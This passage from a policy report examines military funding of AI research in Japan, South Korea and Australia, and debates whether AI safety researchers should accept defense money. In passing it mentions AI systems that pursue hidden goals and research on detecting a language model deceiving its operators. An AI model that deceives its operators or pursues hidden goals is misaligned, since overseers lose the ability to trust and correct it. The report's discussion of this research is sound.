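| 2019 | ¥10.1 billion | 9 | 92 | 3 |
| 2022 | ¥10.1 billion | 11 | 91 | 1 |
| 2024 | ¥10.4 billion | 44 | 159 | 8 |
| 2025 | ¥11.4 billion | 123 | 217 | 20 |
| 2026 | ¥12.9 billion | 291 | 269 | 30 |

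The change from 2016 to 2017 is the best evidence that the norm worked. The budget grew eighteenfold and applications from companies and public institutes nearly quadrupled, but universities submitted one fewer than the year before, so something specific to universities was holding them back. The council issued its statement in March 2017, but its effect is hard to separate from the effects of the two older pledges and of campus protests. University applications also dropped in 2016, but this is weaker evidence because applications from companies and public institutes fell just as sharply.

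### Free publication, with conditions on people

The Japanese program's terms protect publication more firmly than Directive 189 does. ATLA promises not to restrict publication, give researchers secret information or classify their results. Researchers must credit the program and check that publishing won't prevent them from getting a patent. They have to notify ATLA before publishing only if they expect the results to have a major effect on society.

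Outside experts choose the projects, and usefulness for military equipment isn't one of their criteria. An ATLA researcher then advises each team but can't force it to change its plans. A DARPA program manager has much more power over a project. But ATLA chooses the themes. In its leaflet about the program, *安全保障技術研究推進制度のご案内*, the defense ministry excludes purely academic research and gives Japan's technological superiority as the aim.

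Artificial intelligence is one of the program's 23 themes for 2026. ATLA's official list of themes, *令和８年度公募に係る研究テーマについて*, invites work on making an AI system's decisions visible so that people can use it with confidence. The theme also covers malicious or deceptive data, safety, robustness and unfamiliar environments. DARPA funds work on much the same problems. ATLA doesn't define "safety" or specify who should be safe, which gives applicants more freedom than DARPA's numerical targets do.

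The program probably funds little AI safety research, though. Its whole budget is roughly $80 million and covers topics from lasers to artificial blood. Projects in medicine, materials and energy won 24 of the 47 awards in 2026, according to *日本“军事研究”资助应征数激增* (2026), in which the Russian state news agency 俄罗斯卫星通讯社 summarizes a Japanese report.

In research funded by Japan's Ministry of Defense, the lead researcher must be a Japanese citizen. Universities must also assess the risks from the foreign ties of participants, including students. The ministry's questionnaire for this assessment, *研究セキュリティに関する質問票* (Questionnaire on Research Security), uses two lists of foreign organizations, one from Japan's trade ministry and one from the US government.

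### Why Japanese universities changed their minds

Applications from universities to the program rose more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while its budget rose by 24%. The increase in military money therefore can't explain most of the rise in applications.

A shortage of civilian money is a more likely cause. The state has reduced its grants to national universities since 2004, when it made the universities separate corporations. Times Higher Education's *Japanese universities ‘cautiously commit’ to defence research* (2026) also cites financial pressure as a cause, along with growing international tension. But the grants had been falling for twenty years, so the cuts explain why universities needed the money better than they explain why so many applied at once.

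The norm itself had weakened by then. In 2022, the Science Council's president told the government that research with military uses could no longer be simply separated from other research. The government has since turned the council from a state body into a corporation. The newspaper Shinano Mainichi Shimbun argues that this gave the government more room to interfere and badly weakened the base for resisting military research.

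ATLA also made the program easier to accept. In 2025, it added grants that let a university keep the equipment it buys, whereas equipment bought under the older contracts normally goes to ATLA when the project ends. In 2026, it added medicine as a theme, including trauma care and artificial limbs, and more awards went to medicine than to any other theme. So some of the new applicants may have accepted military money only for work they considered humane.

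Shinshu University won three awards in 2026, a year after it lifted its ban. One was for storing hydrogen and methane at normal pressure. Ten other universities also won for the first time. More universities could lift their bans, because one that keeps its ban may lose money and researchers to those without one.

Some future defense research may lack the program's open terms. According to しんぶん赤旗's *武器開発研究 大学に委託/軍事研究所設置も狙う 防衛省の下請け機関化* (2026), the ministry plans a separate program from fiscal 2027 that would commission universities to solve problems the ministry chooses. The ministry also wants to set up a defense laboratory inside a university, open only to people with security clearance and modeled on the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins. The newspaper belongs to the Japanese Communist Party and strongly opposes the plan, but it quotes ATLA's description of the commissioning program.

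The defense ministry can also benefit from civilian research without paying for it. Each year, officials identify civilian projects that match military needs and share the results with the ministry. The Cabinet Secretariat's *総合的な防衛体制の強化に資する取組について（研究開発）* lists about ¥130 billion of such projects for fiscal 2026 in energy, sensing and computing alone, ten times the budget of the program that caused the controversy.

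### The boycott of KAIST

South Korean universities have no comparable tradition of refusing military work, and the best-known attempt to limit it came from abroad. In February 2018, KAIST, a leading science university, opened a defense AI laboratory with Hanwha Systems, part of one of the country's largest arms manufacturers. The laboratory's planned research included command systems, navigation for large underwater drones, pilot training and object recognition.

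That April, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, organized an open letter from more than 50 researchers in about 30 countries who feared that the laboratory would develop autonomous weapons. The signatories would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join its projects until its president promised that the university wouldn't build such weapons without meaningful human control.

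KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, replied that the university had no intention of developing "killer robots" and would not do research that violated human dignity, including work on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The signatories ended the boycott within a week.

The boycott worked quickly because it threatened KAIST's place in international research and because KAIST could meet its narrow demand without giving up the laboratory or the partnership with Hanwha. But nobody outside the university got the power to check the promise, and "meaningful" control has no agreed definition. A navigation method for an unarmed underwater drone might also work on an armed one. The episode shows that foreign academics can force a university to state a limit on its research, but it provides little evidence about what the laboratory studied afterward.

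South Korea has since expanded its military AI research. The Agency for Defense Development, the main military research organization, opened a defense AI center in 2024. Defense agencies also fund specialized university laboratories. What a team can publish depends on its contract and on security reviews. Public budgets don't show how much of this money pays for robustness or assurance rather than drones and command systems that use AI.

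South Korea's civilian work on AI safety is separate from its defense research. The government opened an AI Safety Institute in 2024 inside a state electronics research institute. The country's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, exempts systems used only for defense or national security. As in the EU, a civilian developer may have to meet safety duties that don't apply to a military one.

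### Paying for ethics in Australia

Australia's defense department paid for research on the ethics of military AI. In 2017, it agreed to put about A$50 million over seven years into a research center called Trusted Autonomous Systems. The center brought arms companies, smaller firms and universities together to develop autonomous vehicles and other systems. It also funded academics at the University of New South Wales and the University of Queensland to study the ethics and law of these systems.

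The best-known result is *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (2021), by Kate Devitt and three colleagues from the center and the defense department. It grew out of a 2019 workshop in Canberra with more than 100 people from defense, industry, universities and civil society. Devitt and colleagues grouped the workshop's concerns under five headings: who is responsible for an AI system, how people govern it, why people should trust it, whether its use is lawful and how people can trace its actions.

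They turned these headings into three tools. A developer starts with a checklist covering matters such as the system's military purpose, possible failures and user training. The developer then fills in a risk matrix, with an action, a deadline and a responsible person for each ethical issue. For riskier projects, the contractor also writes a detailed plan for showing that the system will meet legal and ethical requirements.

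Suppose a company is building a drone that identifies enemy vehicles. The checklist could lead its engineers to ask what happens when an ambulance looks like a military truck. In the matrix, they might assign someone to test the classifier on ambulances before the first field trial. The plan would then give the defense department evidence to review before buying the drone.

This is close to the assurance that Khlaaf and West want for military AI, and the report is free for anyone to read and criticize. But Devitt and colleagues presented it as their own work, not government policy, so a project could ignore it. In the matrix, developers estimate the risk that an unresolved issue poses to the project's objectives, so a danger to bystanders might score low if it didn't threaten the project. The method also helps people decide how to build a system responsibly, but helps them less in deciding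 whether the military should have it at all.

### Funding, law, history and alliance

Some entries in the table are inferences from the projects and rules described above.

| Country | Main military payers | Safety problems | Publication | What "safe" mainly means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | The armed forces and defense research programs | Robustness, but the military share is unknown | Subject to secrecy checks | People control weapons; civilian standards stress security |
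| Japan | The defense ministry, through ATLA | Explanation, deceptive data, robustness | Free in the 2015 program | Users can rely on the system; no formal definition |
| South Korea | Defense agencies and arms companies | Little public detail | Depends on the contract and security review | At KAIST, no autonomous weapons without meaningful human control |
| Australia | The defense department, through a research center | Ethics, law and assurance | Ethics method public; other work varies | Lawful use with a responsible person |

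Funding has the clearest effect in Australia. The center paid academics to study military ethics and law, and its staff helped turn those fields into tools for contractors. Some of those academics would have studied the ethics of autonomous weapons anyway, but a civilian funder would have had little reason to pay for a plan that fits into defense contracts.

In Japan, history explains the low number of applications better than funding does. South Korea is also a US ally and faces the same threat from North Korea, but its universities never developed a similar norm. Japanese scientists adopted theirs in reaction to their part in a war of aggression. South Koreans have lived under an armistice with the North since 1953, and male science students can count some doctoral research toward their compulsory military service.

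The Seven Sons' role in China comes more from how the state organizes its universities than from any single grant. A Beihang professor works at an institution with a defense mission even when a civilian foundation pays for the research. Secrecy law also affects what that professor can publish, whether the grant is civilian or military.

Alliances mostly influence who can take part. Japan's security questionnaire includes the US government's list, but other designated research programs use the same questionnaire, so a team might have to complete it even without military funding. Under a 2024 Australian law, researchers need a permit to share controlled technology with many foreign citizens, even inside Australia. The law exempts fundamental research and most sharing with the US and Britain, Australia's partners in the AUKUS defense pact. An Australian team working on a restricted drone project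 could therefore add an American colleague much more easily than an Indian one, whoever funded the work.

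## Should AI safety researchers take military money?

For decades, Japanese scientists decided as a profession whether to take military money. In most other countries, researchers decide individually, and two AI researchers who have written about their decisions reached opposite conclusions.

### A refusal and an acceptance

Benjamin Kuipers, who has worked on AI for more than 50 years, is probably the best-known researcher to refuse military money. He was a conscientious objector during the Vietnam War and became a Quaker in 1975, according to *A Focus on Trust*, Mackenzie's profile in Swarthmore College's magazine. As a doctoral student at MIT, Kuipers designed a "cognitive map", a way for a robot to represent the space around it using only data from its sensors. DARPA then paid for a year of postdoctoral work. Kuipers found that the only agencies likely to fund further research wanted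 it for cruise missiles, and he resolved never to take military money again.

Kuipers explained the decision in an essay, *Why don't I take military funding?* Trinity News, a student newspaper in Dublin, quotes him as saying that "certainly there is virtuous research funded by military agencies". He still turns the money down because he regards refusal as a "testimony", which has to be clear and visible to be useful. If he took Army money for medical robots, colleagues would find it harder to tell what he was refusing and why.

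Kuipers's refusal of military funding was a testimony meant to persuade other people, so the fact that the US built cruise missiles without him doesn't refute him. There is little evidence of how many people he has persuaded. His career shows that a researcher can refuse military money and still succeed, since he supervised 32 doctoral students at the University of Texas and five more at Michigan. But he worked on commonsense knowledge, where he could find plenty of projects without military sponsors, and his success doesn't show how many others who refused had to leave the field.

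Joanna Bryson's *Why I took military funding* (2016) gives two reasons for accepting an Air Force grant after she was approached in 2008. The grant was for improving a method of simulating societies, which she thought worth doing whoever paid, and for studying how cultures differ. Bryson believed that US planners had made mistakes in Afghanistan and Iraq that cost many lives, mostly Afghan and Iraqi, and that a better understanding of culture might have prevented some of those mistakes. Yet she had earlier taken a job in England largely to avoid battlefield robotics, which she describes as the only work in her area of AI that the US was funding from 2000 to 2002.

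Kuipers refuses all military funding, while Bryson refuses only particular projects. Her rule lets a researcher do useful work that his would rule out, but it requires guessing how the military will use the results. A researcher can also refuse military money without being a pacifist. In *Why I do not accept funding from the armed forces*, a university statistician grants that the country may need a military but objects to what its military has done, including drone strikes that killed children. Someone with that view could take the money if the military's conduct changed.

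### Does "basic" mean harmless?

Widder and colleagues argue that the label "basic research" gives academics "moral wiggle room", because they can treat their work as unconnected to war even when the DoD chose the topic with war in mind. University of Michigan STPP (2026), a science policy program, makes a similar argument about the university's partnership with Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. It says security agencies have long paid for research that looks unrelated to weapons because they expect to use it one day. Mathematicians have had the same dispute. In *The Lie of “It’s Just Math”*, Leinster (2020) shared an article by Jade Master, who urged colleagues to "stop letting the military benefit from our work".

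Bryson agrees that basic research isn't innocent but draws the opposite conclusion. A critic asked her how she could do work that might affect where a bomb falls. Bryson answered that she might already be affecting that, because she put her AI software online for anyone to use. The critic replied that the evolution of language, the critic's own subject, couldn't be used for anything good or bad, but Bryson's Air Force proposal was based on research into that subject.

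If anyone can read and use the results, the DoD can use them even when researchers refuse its money, and civilians benefit from work the military paid for. Whitehair and Johnson (2026), in *Evaluating Defense Basic Research Portfolios Through Patent-Paper Linkages*, measured who uses military-funded work by tracing which patents cited papers from 2010 to 2015 funded by DARPA or the Army, Navy or Air Force research offices. Defense firms accounted for roughly a quarter of this use, and other patent holders for the rest.

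Those figures support the claim that the research is open to all. They also partly support Widder and colleagues, since a quarter is a substantial share for research without a specific application in mind. Determining whether military funding raised that share would require a comparison with similar papers that had civilian funding. Patents also leave out secret work and much software. Whitehair works at an institute run by the National Defense Industrial Association, a trade group, though the figure of a quarter doesn't clearly favor either side.

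### The argument over AICRAFT

In early 2026, AE Studio advertised AICRAFT, its small DARPA-funded project for alignment researchers, on an online forum that many of them read. The comments below the advertisement are a good example of how the two sides argue. They are individuals' opinions, and the main objector wrote that a majority of the forum might disagree. The advertisement gives only AE Studio's position, because the company stated that it didn't speak for DARPA or the government. AE Studio was also being paid to run the project it was recruiting for.

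The company argued that armed forces can't use an AI system that pursues hidden goals or behaves unpredictably in new conditions, so military requirements would create well-funded demand for alignment research, and a successful pilot could lead to much larger government investment.

The objector called militaries the worst possible misusers of AI and compared the advertisement to an oil company recruiting at an environmental conference. The objector argued that a military wants alignment so that it can build the most dangerous AI it can still control, and that AI should instead have firm principles of its own, such as peace and respect for the law.

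One reply pointed out that AICRAFT was basic research (budget code 6.1), the kind of work that NSF funds, and argued that the objection made sense only if all basic alignment research should stop. That doesn't follow, because the objector was worried about who would use the research, and the budget code shows only how close the work is to practical use.

A more persuasive reply was that the DoD will build AI systems whether or not alignment researchers help, and that without their help those systems will have "fewer and worse" alignment properties, which is the outcome the objector wanted to prevent. The same commenter too quickly dismissed giving AI firm moral principles as a wish rather than a technical proposal. Making systems act on good values is an established aim of alignment research, even if nobody can yet do it reliably.

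### Would refusal change what the military builds?

The second reply works only if the DoD would use the same amount of AI regardless of its reliability. The objector assumes that better control lets a military use more AI. Suppose an air force flies 100 missions with an AI system that fails on 2% of them, and researchers could halve the failure rate.

| Researchers' choice | Missions | Failure rate | Failures |
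|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| Help, and use stays the same | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| Help, and use triples | 300 | 1% | 3 |

DoD documents support both assumptions. DARPA expected its Assured Autonomy program to lead to wider use of autonomous systems. But under the 2026 AI strategy, the DoD isn't waiting for better alignment before deploying general-purpose models. The reply is therefore more convincing for those models than for weapons and combat vehicles, where Turek wanted stricter evidence.

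The table counts only failures, but the two sides also disagree about the successes. If researchers help and the system is used just as often, 99 missions go as the commanders intended instead of 98. That is an improvement if the missions are justified and makes things worse if they aren't. The two sides disagree about whether a weapon that reliably obeys its commanders counts as safe when other people are its targets. More data about the system wouldn't settle that, and DARPA's definition of AI control leaves it open.

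Taking military money is easiest to defend when the research would be valuable no matter who used it. A method for detecting that a language model is deceiving its operators could help a hospital as well as an army, and a system that no one can control could endanger people on both sides of a war. The argument is much weaker for research that mainly helps a military find or hit targets.

One researcher's decision to accept or refuse DARPA funding probably changes little, because DARPA can usually fund another applicant. Informed Comment (2024), a political commentary site, instead presents wider public opposition as more promising, if it includes scientists and engineers, whose skills the military needs for new weapons.

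The 1970s provide a partial test of what a large withdrawal of defense funding can do. *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) examines the period after DoD funding for university research fell by nearly two-thirds. Universities trained fewer PhDs and produced less research, and fewer PhDs joined the defense industry. In the technologies most exposed to the cuts, defense patenting that drew on science rose at first but declined in the long run.

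That is evidence that academics matter to military technology, though the effect was slow and the cuts also reduced science-based invention in related fields. It is weaker evidence for a boycott, because the money disappeared in the 1970s, whereas if researchers refused it today, the DoD could spend it on companies or its own laboratories.

A boycott also puts pressure on people who disagree with it. During the 1980s dispute over the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a US missile defense program, Jack Ruina's *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* expressed deep concern about the program's goals but urged "extreme caution" in restraining university research or pressuring colleagues. The KAIST boycott partly avoided this problem because its organizers demanded a limit on autonomous weapons rather than an end to all military work.

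### Filling gaps and offsetting companies

AE Studio's prediction that the military would pay for alignment research has partly come true with AI Forge. But the company's reason for expecting the money looks doubtful. The 2026 strategy puts speed first, so the demand comes mainly from DARPA's research managers and could disappear if the program manager or budget changes.

Another argument for taking the money is that public funding makes academics less dependent on AI companies. *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, by Babina, He and colleagues, provides the best evidence for this. It follows researchers at 22 US universities from 2001 to 2017 and compares those whose narrow field suddenly lost at least 40% of its federal funding with those whose field didn't. In fields that had any private money, private funding for the affected researchers rose by 29%. Their publications fell by about 15%, and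 their chance of being named as an inventor on a patent roughly doubled. Companies were also more likely to own the new patents.

The finding applies to federal money in general. Babina and colleagues counted publications in PubMed, a mostly biomedical database, and did not test whether a DoD grant protects openness better than an NSF grant. A grant for fundamental research probably helps an academic stay independent of companies, but a restricted contract might not. AI Forge may not help much either, because companies are involved in it.

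### What surveys of AI researchers show

Three surveys cover attitudes to military AI. The best known is from CSET, the Georgetown research center, by Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), in *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*. RAND, a think tank, surveyed software engineers soon afterward, and CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* compares the two. The largest and most academic sample is in a survey from University College London by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*

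| Survey | When | Who answered | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | March–May 2020 | 160 AI professionals at US companies | Feelings about working on a DoD-funded AI project | 38% positive, nearly 40% neutral, under a quarter negative |
| RAND | December 2020–April 2021 | 1,178 US software engineers | Comfort with military uses of AI | Most comfortable with many uses; 71% uncomfortable with unsupervised lethal force |
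| University College London | June–July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers, 77% at universities or research organizations | How government funding for areas of AI should change | Much less enthusiasm for military AI than for health or education |

Only 7% of respondents to the first survey felt extremely negative about DoD projects, according to a later commentary from CSET. Asked to give, in their own words, the best reason not to work on one, 59% mentioned causing harm. About 65% gave doing good as the best reason to take part.

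Aiken and colleagues also ran an experiment in which each person read about one imaginary contract. For projects in support of US efforts, 86% (18 of 21) were willing to help predict extreme weather for disaster relief, but only 42% (8 of 19) were willing to work on augmented reality headsets for soldiers. The direction of the difference is believable, but with so few people its size is very uncertain.

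The surveys don't show what AI safety researchers think. The first two sampled industry, and in the third, only 4% of respondents named alignment and control as their greatest worry about AI. O'Donovan and colleagues also asked about government spending, and someone who wants less military AI research might still accept a grant for it. Most people contacted for each survey didn't respond, so the answers may not represent even the groups sampled. All three surveys predate the 2026 strategy and AI Forge.

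### Taking the money with conditions

Many people would accept military money for some projects but not others. When Aiken and colleagues asked what would make respondents more willing to work on a DoD project, the most popular answer was a global benefit such as humanitarian relief. A majority also chose funding for basic research only, and about 40% chose defensive uses or stronger commitments on safety. The DoD's 2020 ethical principles made no difference to more than half of respondents, and 67% were not at all familiar with them.

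Accepting only fundamental research is the easiest condition to apply, because a professor can check the contract before signing. It usually keeps the work open, but it doesn't change who chose the problem, which is what Widder and colleagues object to.

Refusing weapons work comes closer to most people's moral concern. *Conflicted Intelligence* (2020), a report on universities and autonomous weapons by the peace organization PAX, takes a similar position and doesn't reject all cooperation with the military. But it's difficult to decide what counts as a weapon. Carnegie Mellon, for example, classified the Crusher vehicle as "non-weapons" research. People can also talk themselves into exceptions. In Scientific American's *Should Scientists and Engineers Resist Taking Military Money?*, the journalist John Horgan, a critic of the Bush administration's foreign policy, describes taking a paid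 assignment to suggest ideas about terrorism. He reasoned that it would do no harm if the ideas didn't violate his principles, and later called this "ethical elasticity".

Some readers of the AICRAFT advertisement asked about the terms of the funding rather than the morality of taking it. They wanted to know who would judge the proposals, who would decide whether to expand the project, who would own the results and what approvals they would need to publish. A researcher who gets written answers before accepting can still walk away, which is much harder after hiring a student.

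Disclosure helps other people judge the work, though it doesn't prevent the funder's influence. A list of grants is less useful than a sentence explaining what each one paid for and whether the funder supplied the dataset or the definition of success. With that information, a reader of a triage paper could see that its measure of "alignment" came from a military program.

Mixing funding sources makes the other conditions easier to enforce. If the DoD pays eight of the ten people in a laboratory, a professor who rejects a new publication rule could lose most of the group. If it pays three, the professor can refuse and still keep most of the group. Those three would still work on problems that suit the DoD, and the professor would have to find civilian money for the other seven. That would become harder if Congress made the deep cuts to NSF that the White House has requested.
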